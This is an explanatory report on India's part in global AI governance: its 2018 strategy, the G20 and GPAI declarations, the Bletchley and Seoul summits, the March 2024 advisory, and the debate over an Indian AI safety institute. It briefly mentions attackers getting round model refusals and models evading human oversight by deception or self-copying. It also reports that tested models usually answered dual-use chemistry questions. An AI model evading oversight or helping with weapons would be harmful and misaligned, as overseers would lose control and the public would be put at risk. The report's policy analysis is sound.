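# India's role in global AI governance and its AI Safety Institute

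## What AI safety institutes do and where India stands in AI

India is the world's most populous country and one of the largest markets for artificial intelligence (AI), but no Indian company is a leading developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Indian government has still tried to influence international AI rules. It has chaired intergovernmental forums, it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and it often claims to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. At home it has relied on existing law and voluntary guidelines, and in January 2025 it announced its own AI safety institute. These efforts bear on how much influence a country can have over AI rules when it has a vast number of AI users but no leading developer.

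"Rules" can mean binding rules, which are legal obligations that a court or regulator can enforce, such as the duties under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The word can also mean voluntary commitments, which are promises that companies or governments can abandon without legal penalty, or global norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not any law backs them. Scholars disagree about how these norms spread from country to country.

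Government testing of AI models began as a voluntary commitment by companies. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, trace it to the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had only briefed officials on the possible risks of their newest models. At the summit, the participating companies agreed to independent testing, and the British government set up an AI Safety Institute to develop its own ability to test models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon had equivalents.

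### How an institute tests a model

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for measuring their risks, usually without the power to make rules. It needs access to a model before it can test it. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before and after their release. The American equivalent works through agreements with individual companies, and in May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

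Testers can get much more access to a model than customers do. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want this because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and an attacker who gets round the refusal can use that ability. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre needs no agreement to test models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. It has assessed one of these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

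Once testers have access to a model, they look for specific dangerous abilities. The British institute studies how far AI systems can assist with cyberattacks, carry out AI research by themselves, copy themselves without human help and manipulate people. A central concept is "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

One example of this work is a chemistry test from October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but Scale picked realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. The roughly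 30 frontier models it tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the ability being tested. Even so, the score is only indirect evidence of danger, since correct written answers do not establish that a novice could carry out the chemistry. A more direct method is to measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. This method is still developing, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

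Test results go to officials and to the developer, which may fix a weakness before release. In the United States, experts from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through a joint task force. It is harder to decide how much to tell the public. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with little money or time to establish beforehand which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

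The remaining task is to improve the measurements. Two teams can test the same model and reach different results because they set it up differently, score its answers differently or put different amounts of effort into getting its best performance. Institutes therefore publish guides and free software, such as Inspect, the British institute's evaluation tool.

A testing body produces evidence but, unlike a regulator, cannot order a company to do something or penalise it for refusing. A bad result changes a product only if the company acts on it or if another authority has the legal power to intervene. Some institutions combine the two functions. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out that the EU's AI Office, which serves as the EU's safety institute, has legal powers under the Artificial Intelligence Act, while the British institute has no regulatory powers.

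### The British, American and Singaporean bodies in 2026

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister responsible wrote that it would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes covered. In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published in July 2026, ministers announced that responsibility for the institute would pass from the science and technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

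The American AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by late October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its commercial and strategic duties are to examine "adversary" systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A third country that uses both American and Chinese models has good reason to want test results from other sources too.

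CAISSI also has little money and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The wider American system is also hard to inspect. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according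 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Singapore's situation is the closest of the three to India's, since it too has no leading frontier developer. It gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and put a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in overall charge of policy and foreign partnerships. The centre's work on trust technologies, which includes AI safety, draws on a $50 million grant that began in October 2022.

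The Singapore AISI has specialised in two areas. The first is languages and cultures, because some failures appear only when people use a model in a language other than English. It has worked with Japan's institute to translate safety tests into several languages, and with Canada's to examine whether AI models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. The second area is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Singapore and South Korean institutes have jointly tested whether agents leak confidential data during routine work.

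IMDA has turned some of this expertise into services for industry. In October 2026, it introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). For frontier models, however, Singapore has to reach agreements with foreign companies. In June 2026, it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to work together on AI safety and security (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). The agreement came amid worldwide concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown software vulnerabilities by itself.

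### The international network

Governments began to connect these bodies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to share testing resources, exchange findings and cooperate on monitoring harms. India did not sign it, but it joined a broader ministerial statement at the summit and had signed the Bletchley declaration the year before. Mohanty and Bharadwaj read both the ministerial statement and the declaration as endorsing the idea of safety institutes.

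The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but are not listed separately from the European Union, while Kenya is a member even though it had not signed. India is not a member. It is hard to attribute this to India's lack of a frontier developer, because Kenya and Singapore also lack one.

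In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and neither do the names of the British and American bodies. The network's stated purpose is now to build a shared scientific understanding of what advanced models can do and internationally recognised ways to measure it.

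Its output is technical. Members run joint tests and have published a list of practices they agree on for automated evaluations, along with the questions they consider open. Shortly before meeting again in Seoul in 2026, they completed their first best-practice guide, mainly for independent testing firms. It covers how to define an evaluation's aim, choose suitable tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, keep records and find errors. Members do not have to follow the guide, but it can still become a norm if testing firms, companies and government buyers come to expect it. The participating countries have the first say over its content.

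### India's resources

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme the government launched in March 2024. Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (February 11, 2026)* (2026) puts the mission's budget at Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time).

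The mission has seven strands:

- computing capacity;
- an innovation centre for developing Indian models;
- a platform for datasets;
- the development of applications;
- skills training, under the name FutureSkills;
- finance for start-ups;
- Safe and Trusted AI, to which India's own safety institute belongs.

The budget therefore mostly funds industrial policy, so comparing it with the £66 million that Britain spends each year on its institute alone would be misleading.

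The government's most detailed recent figures are in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary that its Press Information Bureau (PIB) issued on 15 February 2026. By then, the mission had brought more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, into a national facility that offers subsidised access. The target is 100,000. AIKosh, the dataset platform, held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 "sectoral" models. The mission and related schemes were supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and 570 data laboratories in smaller cities were teaching skills such as data annotation. According to the summary, nearly 90% of Indian start-ups use AI in some form.

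These numbers measure breadth, and the count of 273 doesn't show how good the models are. A model built for one sector can be useful to a hospital or a farm adviser without coming near the frontier. In February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told Parliament that Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy report for 2025 ranked India third in the world for the competitiveness and liveliness of its AI sector. He added that India was the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Both rankings are signs of a large and active technical workforce, but they don't show that India has a company able to build a leading model.

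India does have developers with an international profile. IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026) reports that Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of India's Sarvam AI, joined a small group of technology leaders for talks with heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. But the five companies whose testing agreements NIST and Axios describe are all American, and the foreign models that the American centre has assessed include two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An Indian business or ministry that wants one of the most capable models must pay a foreign company for access or download a model with open weights.

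Indian researchers can examine an open-weight model for safety without anyone's permission if they have the chips and expertise. The committee that drafted India's governance guidelines recommended making computing power and evaluation data available for this purpose. Researchers can also test a closed model through its public service, but they need the developer's consent to examine it before release or with its safeguards removed. India can obtain that consent without a law compelling it. Companies that want Indian customers have a commercial reason to cooperate, and India can offer testers who work in the 22 languages listed in its constitution. Tests written in English are likely to miss failures in those languages.

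## 2018 to 2023: from a national strategy to chairing international forums

The Indian government had worked out most of its international position on AI before any country had a safety institute. In the budget speech for 2018–19, the finance minister told NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national AI programme. NITI Aayog responded in June 2018 with a discussion paper, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which used the slogan "#AIforAll".

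### The 2018 strategy

NITI Aayog admitted that India was "some distance away" from regularly producing pioneering AI and tried to turn this late start into an advantage. India would adapt foreign technology to Indian problems while building up its own research. The paper concentrates on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport, which NITI Aayog chose for their social benefit. In farming, for example, it thought private companies acting alone might find investment neither profitable nor efficient, so the government would have to lead.

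India's claim to an international role grew out of this plan. NITI Aayog reasoned that India's problems were so large and varied that a system able to solve them would also work in other developing countries, and it called India a "garage" for emerging economies. On this view, a country can lead in AI by using it well, without inventing the most advanced models. NITI Aayog did not test whether Indian systems would work elsewhere. A crop-advice system trained on Indian soils and languages might need a lot of rebuilding before it was useful in Kenya.

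NITI Aayog recommended two tiers of research centres, one for basic research and one for applications, as well as a shared computing platform and a national marketplace for data, data labelling and finished models. It also wanted India to take the lead in founding a "CERN for AI", an international research body named after the European particle physics laboratory.

Its chapter on risk dealt with bias, opaque decisions, privacy and legal liability. NITI Aayog asked for a data protection law, rules for particular sectors and an ethics council at each research centre. On liability it floated a scheme that favoured developers:

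- a victim would have to show negligence, whereas under strict liability a developer pays even when it is not at fault;
- a "safe harbour" would limit the liability of developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor a product;
- each party would pay only for its own share of the harm;
- nobody could sue over harm that was merely speculative or feared.

The last rule would suit a faulty medical tool better than a model that might help someone build a weapon, because with such a model the aim is to act before any harm occurs. NITI Aayog did want to learn from failures, and it cited the airline industry's practice of investigating each accident to prevent a repeat, but that practice also begins only after an accident.

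Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, responded quickly in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*. They welcomed the strategy as a significant step but found it weak on privacy, ethics, fairness, accessibility and accountability.

NITI Aayog had deliberately left out costs and details of execution, which it wanted to settle through wider consultation. According to *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, said that a task force would quickly implement the suggestions. Progress was slow. Parliament did not pass the Digital Personal Data Protection Act until 2023. Shared computing and public datasets received large-scale funding only with the IndiaAI Mission of 2024, and at the end of 2023 there was still no CERN for AI.

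### The 2021 principles

NITI Aayog returned to the risks of AI in February 2021 with *Approach Document for India Part 1*, prepared with the World Economic Forum. It proposed seven principles: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values. OpenGov Asia reported that the document examined the ethics of "narrow AI", systems that solve specific problems that would otherwise need a human expert. It therefore had little bearing on the general-purpose models that dominated the international debate two years later.

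The second part, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), followed in August 2021 and set out separate actions for government and the private sector to put the principles into practice. NITI Aayog had presented an earlier draft, open for comment until 15 January 2021, as a framework for the "enforcement" of the principles, but the final title used the word "operationalizing". NITI Aayog could not have enforced them anyway, since it advises the government and has no power to regulate companies. A third paper, which Analytics Drift covered, applied the principles to facial recognition.

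The series did draw universities into AI policy. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras contributed to both of the 2021 documents, according to *Responsible AI Policy*, a page from CeRAI, the institute's responsible AI centre. Responsibility for AI then moved to MeitY. *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, an article from the Observer Research Foundation, described the ministry as the new lead agency for 2022. When members of Parliament asked MeitY in 2023 what it was doing about the risks of AI, it cited NITI Aayog's papers. By then the principles served as reference material for officials and companies, with no penalty for ignoring them.

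### The G20 declaration, September 2023

India took over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, on 1 December 2022 and hosted its leaders in New Delhi in September 2023. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China and the European Union all had to accept the summit's final text. The leaders admitted the African Union as a permanent member, which strengthened India's claim to have used its presidency on behalf of developing countries.

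The G20 leaders gave AI a single paragraph, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". It begins with prosperity and the growth of the digital economy, then lists matters that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, fairness, safety, human oversight and privacy. The leaders reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles and said they would "endeavour to share information" about using AI in the digital economy. They also committed to "pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" and to "promote responsible AI" for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

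The paragraph uses the firmer "will" for innovation and development, but elsewhere uses "endeavour", which is a commitment only to try. It does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or the testing of models before release.

The leaders promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that checks whether members keep their promises, chose this sentence as the AI commitment to track in its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). The promise is easy to keep because a government can largely meet it by attending more meetings.

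India put more effort into digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that it has built at home. Its best-known examples are the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment system. DPI gave the "garage" argument some practical support, because India could offer other countries systems that already worked for hundreds of millions of people. The leaders described DPI as "an evolving concept" and responded to three Indian initiatives:

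- they "welcome" a G20 framework for building and governing DPI, which they call "voluntary and suggested";
- they "welcome" India's plan for an online repository where countries can share their systems;
- they "take note of" the One Future Alliance, India's proposal to give low- and middle-income countries training, technical help and "adequate funding support".

In diplomatic usage, governments that "welcome" a plan approve of it, whereas governments that "take note" of one neither endorse nor reject it. The alliance was the only one of the three initiatives that would have required someone to pay for other countries' systems, and it got the weakest response. India had won acceptance of the idea of DPI but no money for spreading it. (Whether other states went on to change what they do is a question for the later discussion of global norms.)

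### India at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley summit followed two months later. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, represented India.

India, along with the EU and 27 other countries including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw particular danger in highly capable general-purpose models, which people might misuse or fail to align with human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety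 on the developers of frontier AI and agreed to support an international network of scientific research on its safety.

Parts of the declaration nonetheless closely follow the G20 text. Both documents list the same eleven concerns in the same order, from human rights to data protection, with small changes in wording such as "bias mitigation" for "biases". Both also favour a "pro-innovation" approach that "takes into account the risks associated with" AI, though the Bletchley Declaration adds the word "proportionate".

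The overlap is concrete evidence that wording from India's G20 presidency reached a document on frontier risk, though India does not deserve sole credit. Britain had also agreed to the G20 text, and diplomats often reuse language that all the governments involved have already accepted. The Bletchley signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity, which fitted India's priorities.

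The declaration's main concern was models whose abilities even their developers do not fully understand, but Chandrasekhar's own remarks drew mostly on the history of social media, where the harm comes from services already in use. He called for platforms to be more accountable for harm to their users, and said governments had learned over the previous 10 to 15 years that it was a mistake to let innovation get ahead of regulation. He also argued that technology should always be for the good. "Words like AI for good are something I don't understand", he told the plenary, as ThePrint reported, although "for Good and for All" was part of the heading that G20 leaders had approved in New Delhi.

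India was absent from the part of the summit that led most directly to safety institutes. The agreement with companies on testing appears in a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which names ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not India. The document covers a single session, so India may have been absent because it was not invited rather than because it refused. But the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement on safety institutes six months later, again without India.

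### GPAI and the December 2023 declaration

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which India joined as a founding member in June 2020, gave the country a forum with an agenda closer to its own. GPAI is an intergovernmental group in which experts from universities, companies and civil society work on practical projects in areas such as data governance and the future of work. It does not make binding rules. Its members, which do not include China, commit to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose own members are mostly rich democracies.

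In 2022, India was elected council chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes. The post rotates, and Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government page, lists India as incoming chair for 2023, lead chair for 2024 and outgoing chair for 2025. Accounts of India's chairmanship often give the wrong starting date. ETV Bharat, for example, reported that India would take over from France in November 2022. The ministers' declaration from the Tokyo summit (GPAI, 2022) names Japan as lead chair for 2023, and *GPAI Summit 2022 Held* (2022), from Japan's economy ministry, METI, dates Japan's one-year term from November 2022.

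India joined GPAI's leadership in November 2022, but Japan led the group for the following year. Indian officials did not always make this distinction. The government's IndiaAI website reports that Chandrasekhar spoke at Bletchley of India "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI. India was still the incoming chair at the time.

India hosted GPAI's annual summit in New Delhi in December 2023, as Japan's term as lead chair was ending. On 13 December the ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). They recognised "the need for equitable access to resources" and backed India's plan to use its year as lead chair to support projects that widen access to computing power, varied datasets, algorithms, software and places to test AI, provided this respects intellectual property and data protection law. They also supported developing skills, infrastructure and risk management, including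 in low- and middle-income countries, and made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI. Agriculture had been one of NITI Aayog's five sectors in 2018.

All 29 members adopted the declaration unanimously, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a Press Trust of India report. Chandrasekhar told reporters that the declaration sought to make the benefits of AI available to the whole world, including the Global South. The declaration itself uses the term "low and middle-income countries". These countries were a minority in GPAI, and the ministers promised to seek more members among them. The ministers did not specify a sum of money, an amount of computing power or a deadline. They endorsed India's "intention", which left India and any willing members to find the resources.

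The Bletchley and GPAI declarations, issued six weeks apart, address different problems. The Bletchley declaration focuses on the danger that a few companies might build models too powerful to control, and its remedies are testing, transparency and shared research. The GPAI declaration, issued in New Delhi, proposes sharing the means to build and use AI, since most countries might otherwise lack them. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley text and never in the GPAI one. The risks listed by the GPAI ministers were disinformation, unemployment, unfairness and threats to rights and democratic values. The Bletchley declaration expresses general support for developing countries but does not mention computing power or datasets.

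India endorsed both declarations, as did many other governments, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and France. Neither text was binding, and the GPAI ministers praised the Bletchley declaration as a step towards trustworthy AI. The two agendas also share some practical needs, because a country without chips, data and trained researchers cannot independently check a developer's safety claims. They conflict over the most dangerous models, since wider access lets more people misuse them, and neither declaration contains a rule for deciding such cases. India's own priorities are clearer from its plans for the coming year as GPAI's lead chair, which it had organised around access. It had no comparable project on frontier risk.

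In the 2023 declaration, the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". In 2024, with India as lead chair, members met again in New Delhi and announced an integrated partnership with the OECD that kept the GPAI name. The Belgrade declaration of December 2024 (GPAI, 2024) describes the partnership as bringing OECD members and GPAI countries together "on equal footing". This gave India, which is not an OECD member, an equal seat beside the rich countries that had written the OECD's AI principles, but GPAI gave up some of the independence that the ministers had wanted for it a year earlier.

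### Statements on regulation in 2023

While India negotiated these texts, its ministers gave different answers at home about whether they would regulate AI. In March 2023 MeitY presented slides, *Proposed Digital India Act* (2023), on a law to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. The proposal covered high-risk AI systems. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, it included a framework for testing their quality and rules on algorithmic accountability.

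On 5 April Vaishnaw, MeitY's cabinet minister, appeared to rule out regulation. In a written reply to Parliament, he acknowledged the ethical concerns and risks but said the government had no plans for an AI law or for controls on the technology's growth, Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reported. A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government to ask for immediate action on AI, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

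Two months later Chandrasekhar, Vaishnaw's junior minister, seemed to take the opposite position. He told a press conference on 9 June that "we will regulate AI as we regulate Web 3 or any emerging technologies" so that they do not harm "digital citizens" (ThePrint's *Will regulate AI and ensure it doesn't harm digital citizens*). AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* called this a U-turn.

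The policy had changed less than the public message. MeitY had put AI into its plans for the Digital India Act before Vaishnaw's reply, so Chandrasekhar was returning to an existing proposal. The two ministers' statements can also be reconciled. The government could decline to pass a separate AI law or restrain the industry's growth, and still address harm to users through a general law on digital services. Chandrasekhar said at an event on the proposed act that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, and that the government would regulate AI only "through the prism of user harm" (BusinessWorld's *MoS Chandrasekhar says AI will be regulated only to prevent user harm*). He expected sectoral regulators, such as the central bank, to add their own safeguards.

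The year's last statement was more cautious still. On 6 December, a week before the GPAI declaration, Chandrasekhar answered a parliamentary question about AI policy and global rules. His reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), accepts the need for "guardrails for ethical & safe use". It cites the new data protection act, the Information Technology Act and the existing rules for online platforms as legal protection. It does not propose an AI law or mention the Digital India Act. Chambers notes in its 2025 guide that the government had still not circulated a draft of that act.

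## 2024: the debate over whether India needed a safety institute

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the demand two weeks later. Companies that feared overregulation could therefore cite a recent example when the government began to consider an AI safety institute later that year.

### The March advisory

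MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is an advisory to "intermediaries", the legal term for services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. It followed a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links its timing to the approaching national elections and to an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist.

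The ministry's main instructions were to:

- obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models available, and label their output as fallible;
- ensure that AI models do not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the electoral process;
- stop users from publishing unlawful content with the help of AI;
- attach a permanent identifier to synthetic material that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake;
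- report to the ministry within 15 days on the action taken.

The demand for permission caused the most trouble. MeitY did not define "unreliable", name an office to decide applications or list tests a model had to pass. Every large language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have read the clause as covering them all. The government also had no specialist body for testing models, so it is hard to see how officials would have told a reliable model from an unreliable one.

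The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* (2024) explains that advisories do not create binding rules in Indian law, though they indicate how the government is thinking. ThePrint's opinion article *AI governance a delicate dance between innovation & oversight* argued that MeitY had gone well beyond the scope of the existing rules for online platforms. But the ministry had asked for immediate compliance and reminded companies that breaking the Information Technology Act could lead to prosecution, so a small company could not easily tell which parts it was free to ignore.

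Start-up founders and investors objected strongly to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the legal website IPRMENTLAW (2024). On 15 March MeitY replaced it. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reported that the new version no longer required prior approval or a status report. The other obligations remained in immediate effect but in milder language, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

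Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick withdrawal as proof of the government's agility. *Beyond the AI Advisory*, by the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras (CeRAI), calls the original notice timely given the coming elections, but sees the "unfortunate back and forth" as a reason for more consultation. CeRAI's reading is more convincing. The ministry corrected itself quickly, but founders could have told it about the problem before 1 March if it had asked them.

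Both supporters and opponents of a safety institute could cite the episode. The exam-preparation site StudyIQ outlines the case for an Indian institute and discusses the March advisory among the lessons of earlier initiatives. It recommends a technical agency for research, testing and standards, independent of regulators and enforcement authorities. Such an agency could have told MeitY which models were unreliable, and for what uses, before the ministry decided whether to restrict any of them.

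### India at the Seoul summit

Leaders and ministers agreed to separate texts at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the annex, they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

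India signed neither text. The Australian government's copy of the declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) lists the same signatories as the annex. Since India was missing from the leaders' agreements as a whole, it is unlikely to have stayed out because it objected to safety institutes in particular. The following day, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in endorsing safety institutes in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

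The ministers affirmed the "unique role of AI safety institutes and other relevant institutions" in international cooperation. They planned to share best practices and test datasets through these bodies and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognised that testing methods must account for cultural and linguistic diversity, an area in which India had expertise. The phrase "other relevant institutions" meant a country could take part in this work without founding an institute.

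The leaders had gone a little further, writing that their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and setting up shared technical resources. These are more sensitive forms of cooperation than exchanging good practice.

The ministerial statement is more specific about the dangers of frontier AI than the Bletchley Declaration, which India had signed six months earlier. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deception or copying itself. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

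Little of this placed an immediate burden on India. The ministers acknowledged a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and India had no frontier models. But India had also joined a plan to define dangerous levels of capability, and it would need people who could measure capability if it wanted to influence those definitions.

### The case for an institute

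Mohanty and Bharadwaj published their essay for Carnegie India on 28 June, five weeks after the Seoul summit. They argued that the government should bring the main interested groups together to discuss a national institute, and gave reasons related to expertise, business and diplomacy.

On expertise, they pointed out that safety was already one of the seven strands of the IndiaAI Mission, which had begun work on Indian tools and frameworks. An institute could give this work technical expertise and institutional backing. But the mission could fund researchers without creating an institute, and by December 2024 it had chosen eight "responsible AI" projects, most of them based at universities. IIT Jodhpur was to study "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and Civic Data Labs' ParakhAI project was to build open-source tools for auditing algorithms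 with public participation. Other teams worked on privacy, bias and explaining a model's decisions. These grants could produce useful methods, but they did not give anyone the continuing job of testing new models for the government or representing India in meetings with foreign institutes.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj also expected companies to support the idea, because they thought national testing capacity could "help counteract burdensome regulation" and make it easier for companies to work across markets with compatible rules. A ministry that can measure a specific risk has less reason to demand permission for every doubtful model, as the March advisory did. But the same capacity could also make regulation easier, since a ministry can require companies to pass an official test once one exists.

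Their diplomatic argument was that an institute would keep India involved in international discussions on safety, including at the summit in France. India did not need an institute to attend summits, since it had attended those at Bletchley and Seoul without one. The argument is stronger for technical meetings, where participants compare test results and a government without testers has little to contribute.

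### Two camps and a proposed alternative

Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, found opinion divided when he talked to people in industry, government and civil society. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri 2024), published on 17 September, describes one group that favoured an institute designed on India's terms and another that doubted its value.

Supporters hoped an Indian institute would encourage other countries in the Global South to set up their own, so that rich countries would not dominate writing global norms. They also thought it could supply testing skills that the government might lack. Their argument depends on the new network having some influence. Some of the experts Chaudhuri cites expected the network to set global standards for AI safety, while others thought it would at most create norms for governments to consider when they wrote their own rules. Either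 way, a country outside the network would have less say.

The idea of India as a "bridge" between North and South also assumes that countries in the South want similar things and would accept India as an intermediary. Chaudhuri cautions that national priorities compete within these broad groups. People involved in the GPAI negotiations told him that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety. India could raise that concern with the network, but the network is a group of technical bodies that compare tests, and it has no large stock of chips to distribute. Its members could still design tests for more languages and share them cheaply, which would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own.

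Doubters, including industry representatives and policymakers, feared that an institute would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation" in a field where several ministries already had their own views. Some also asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

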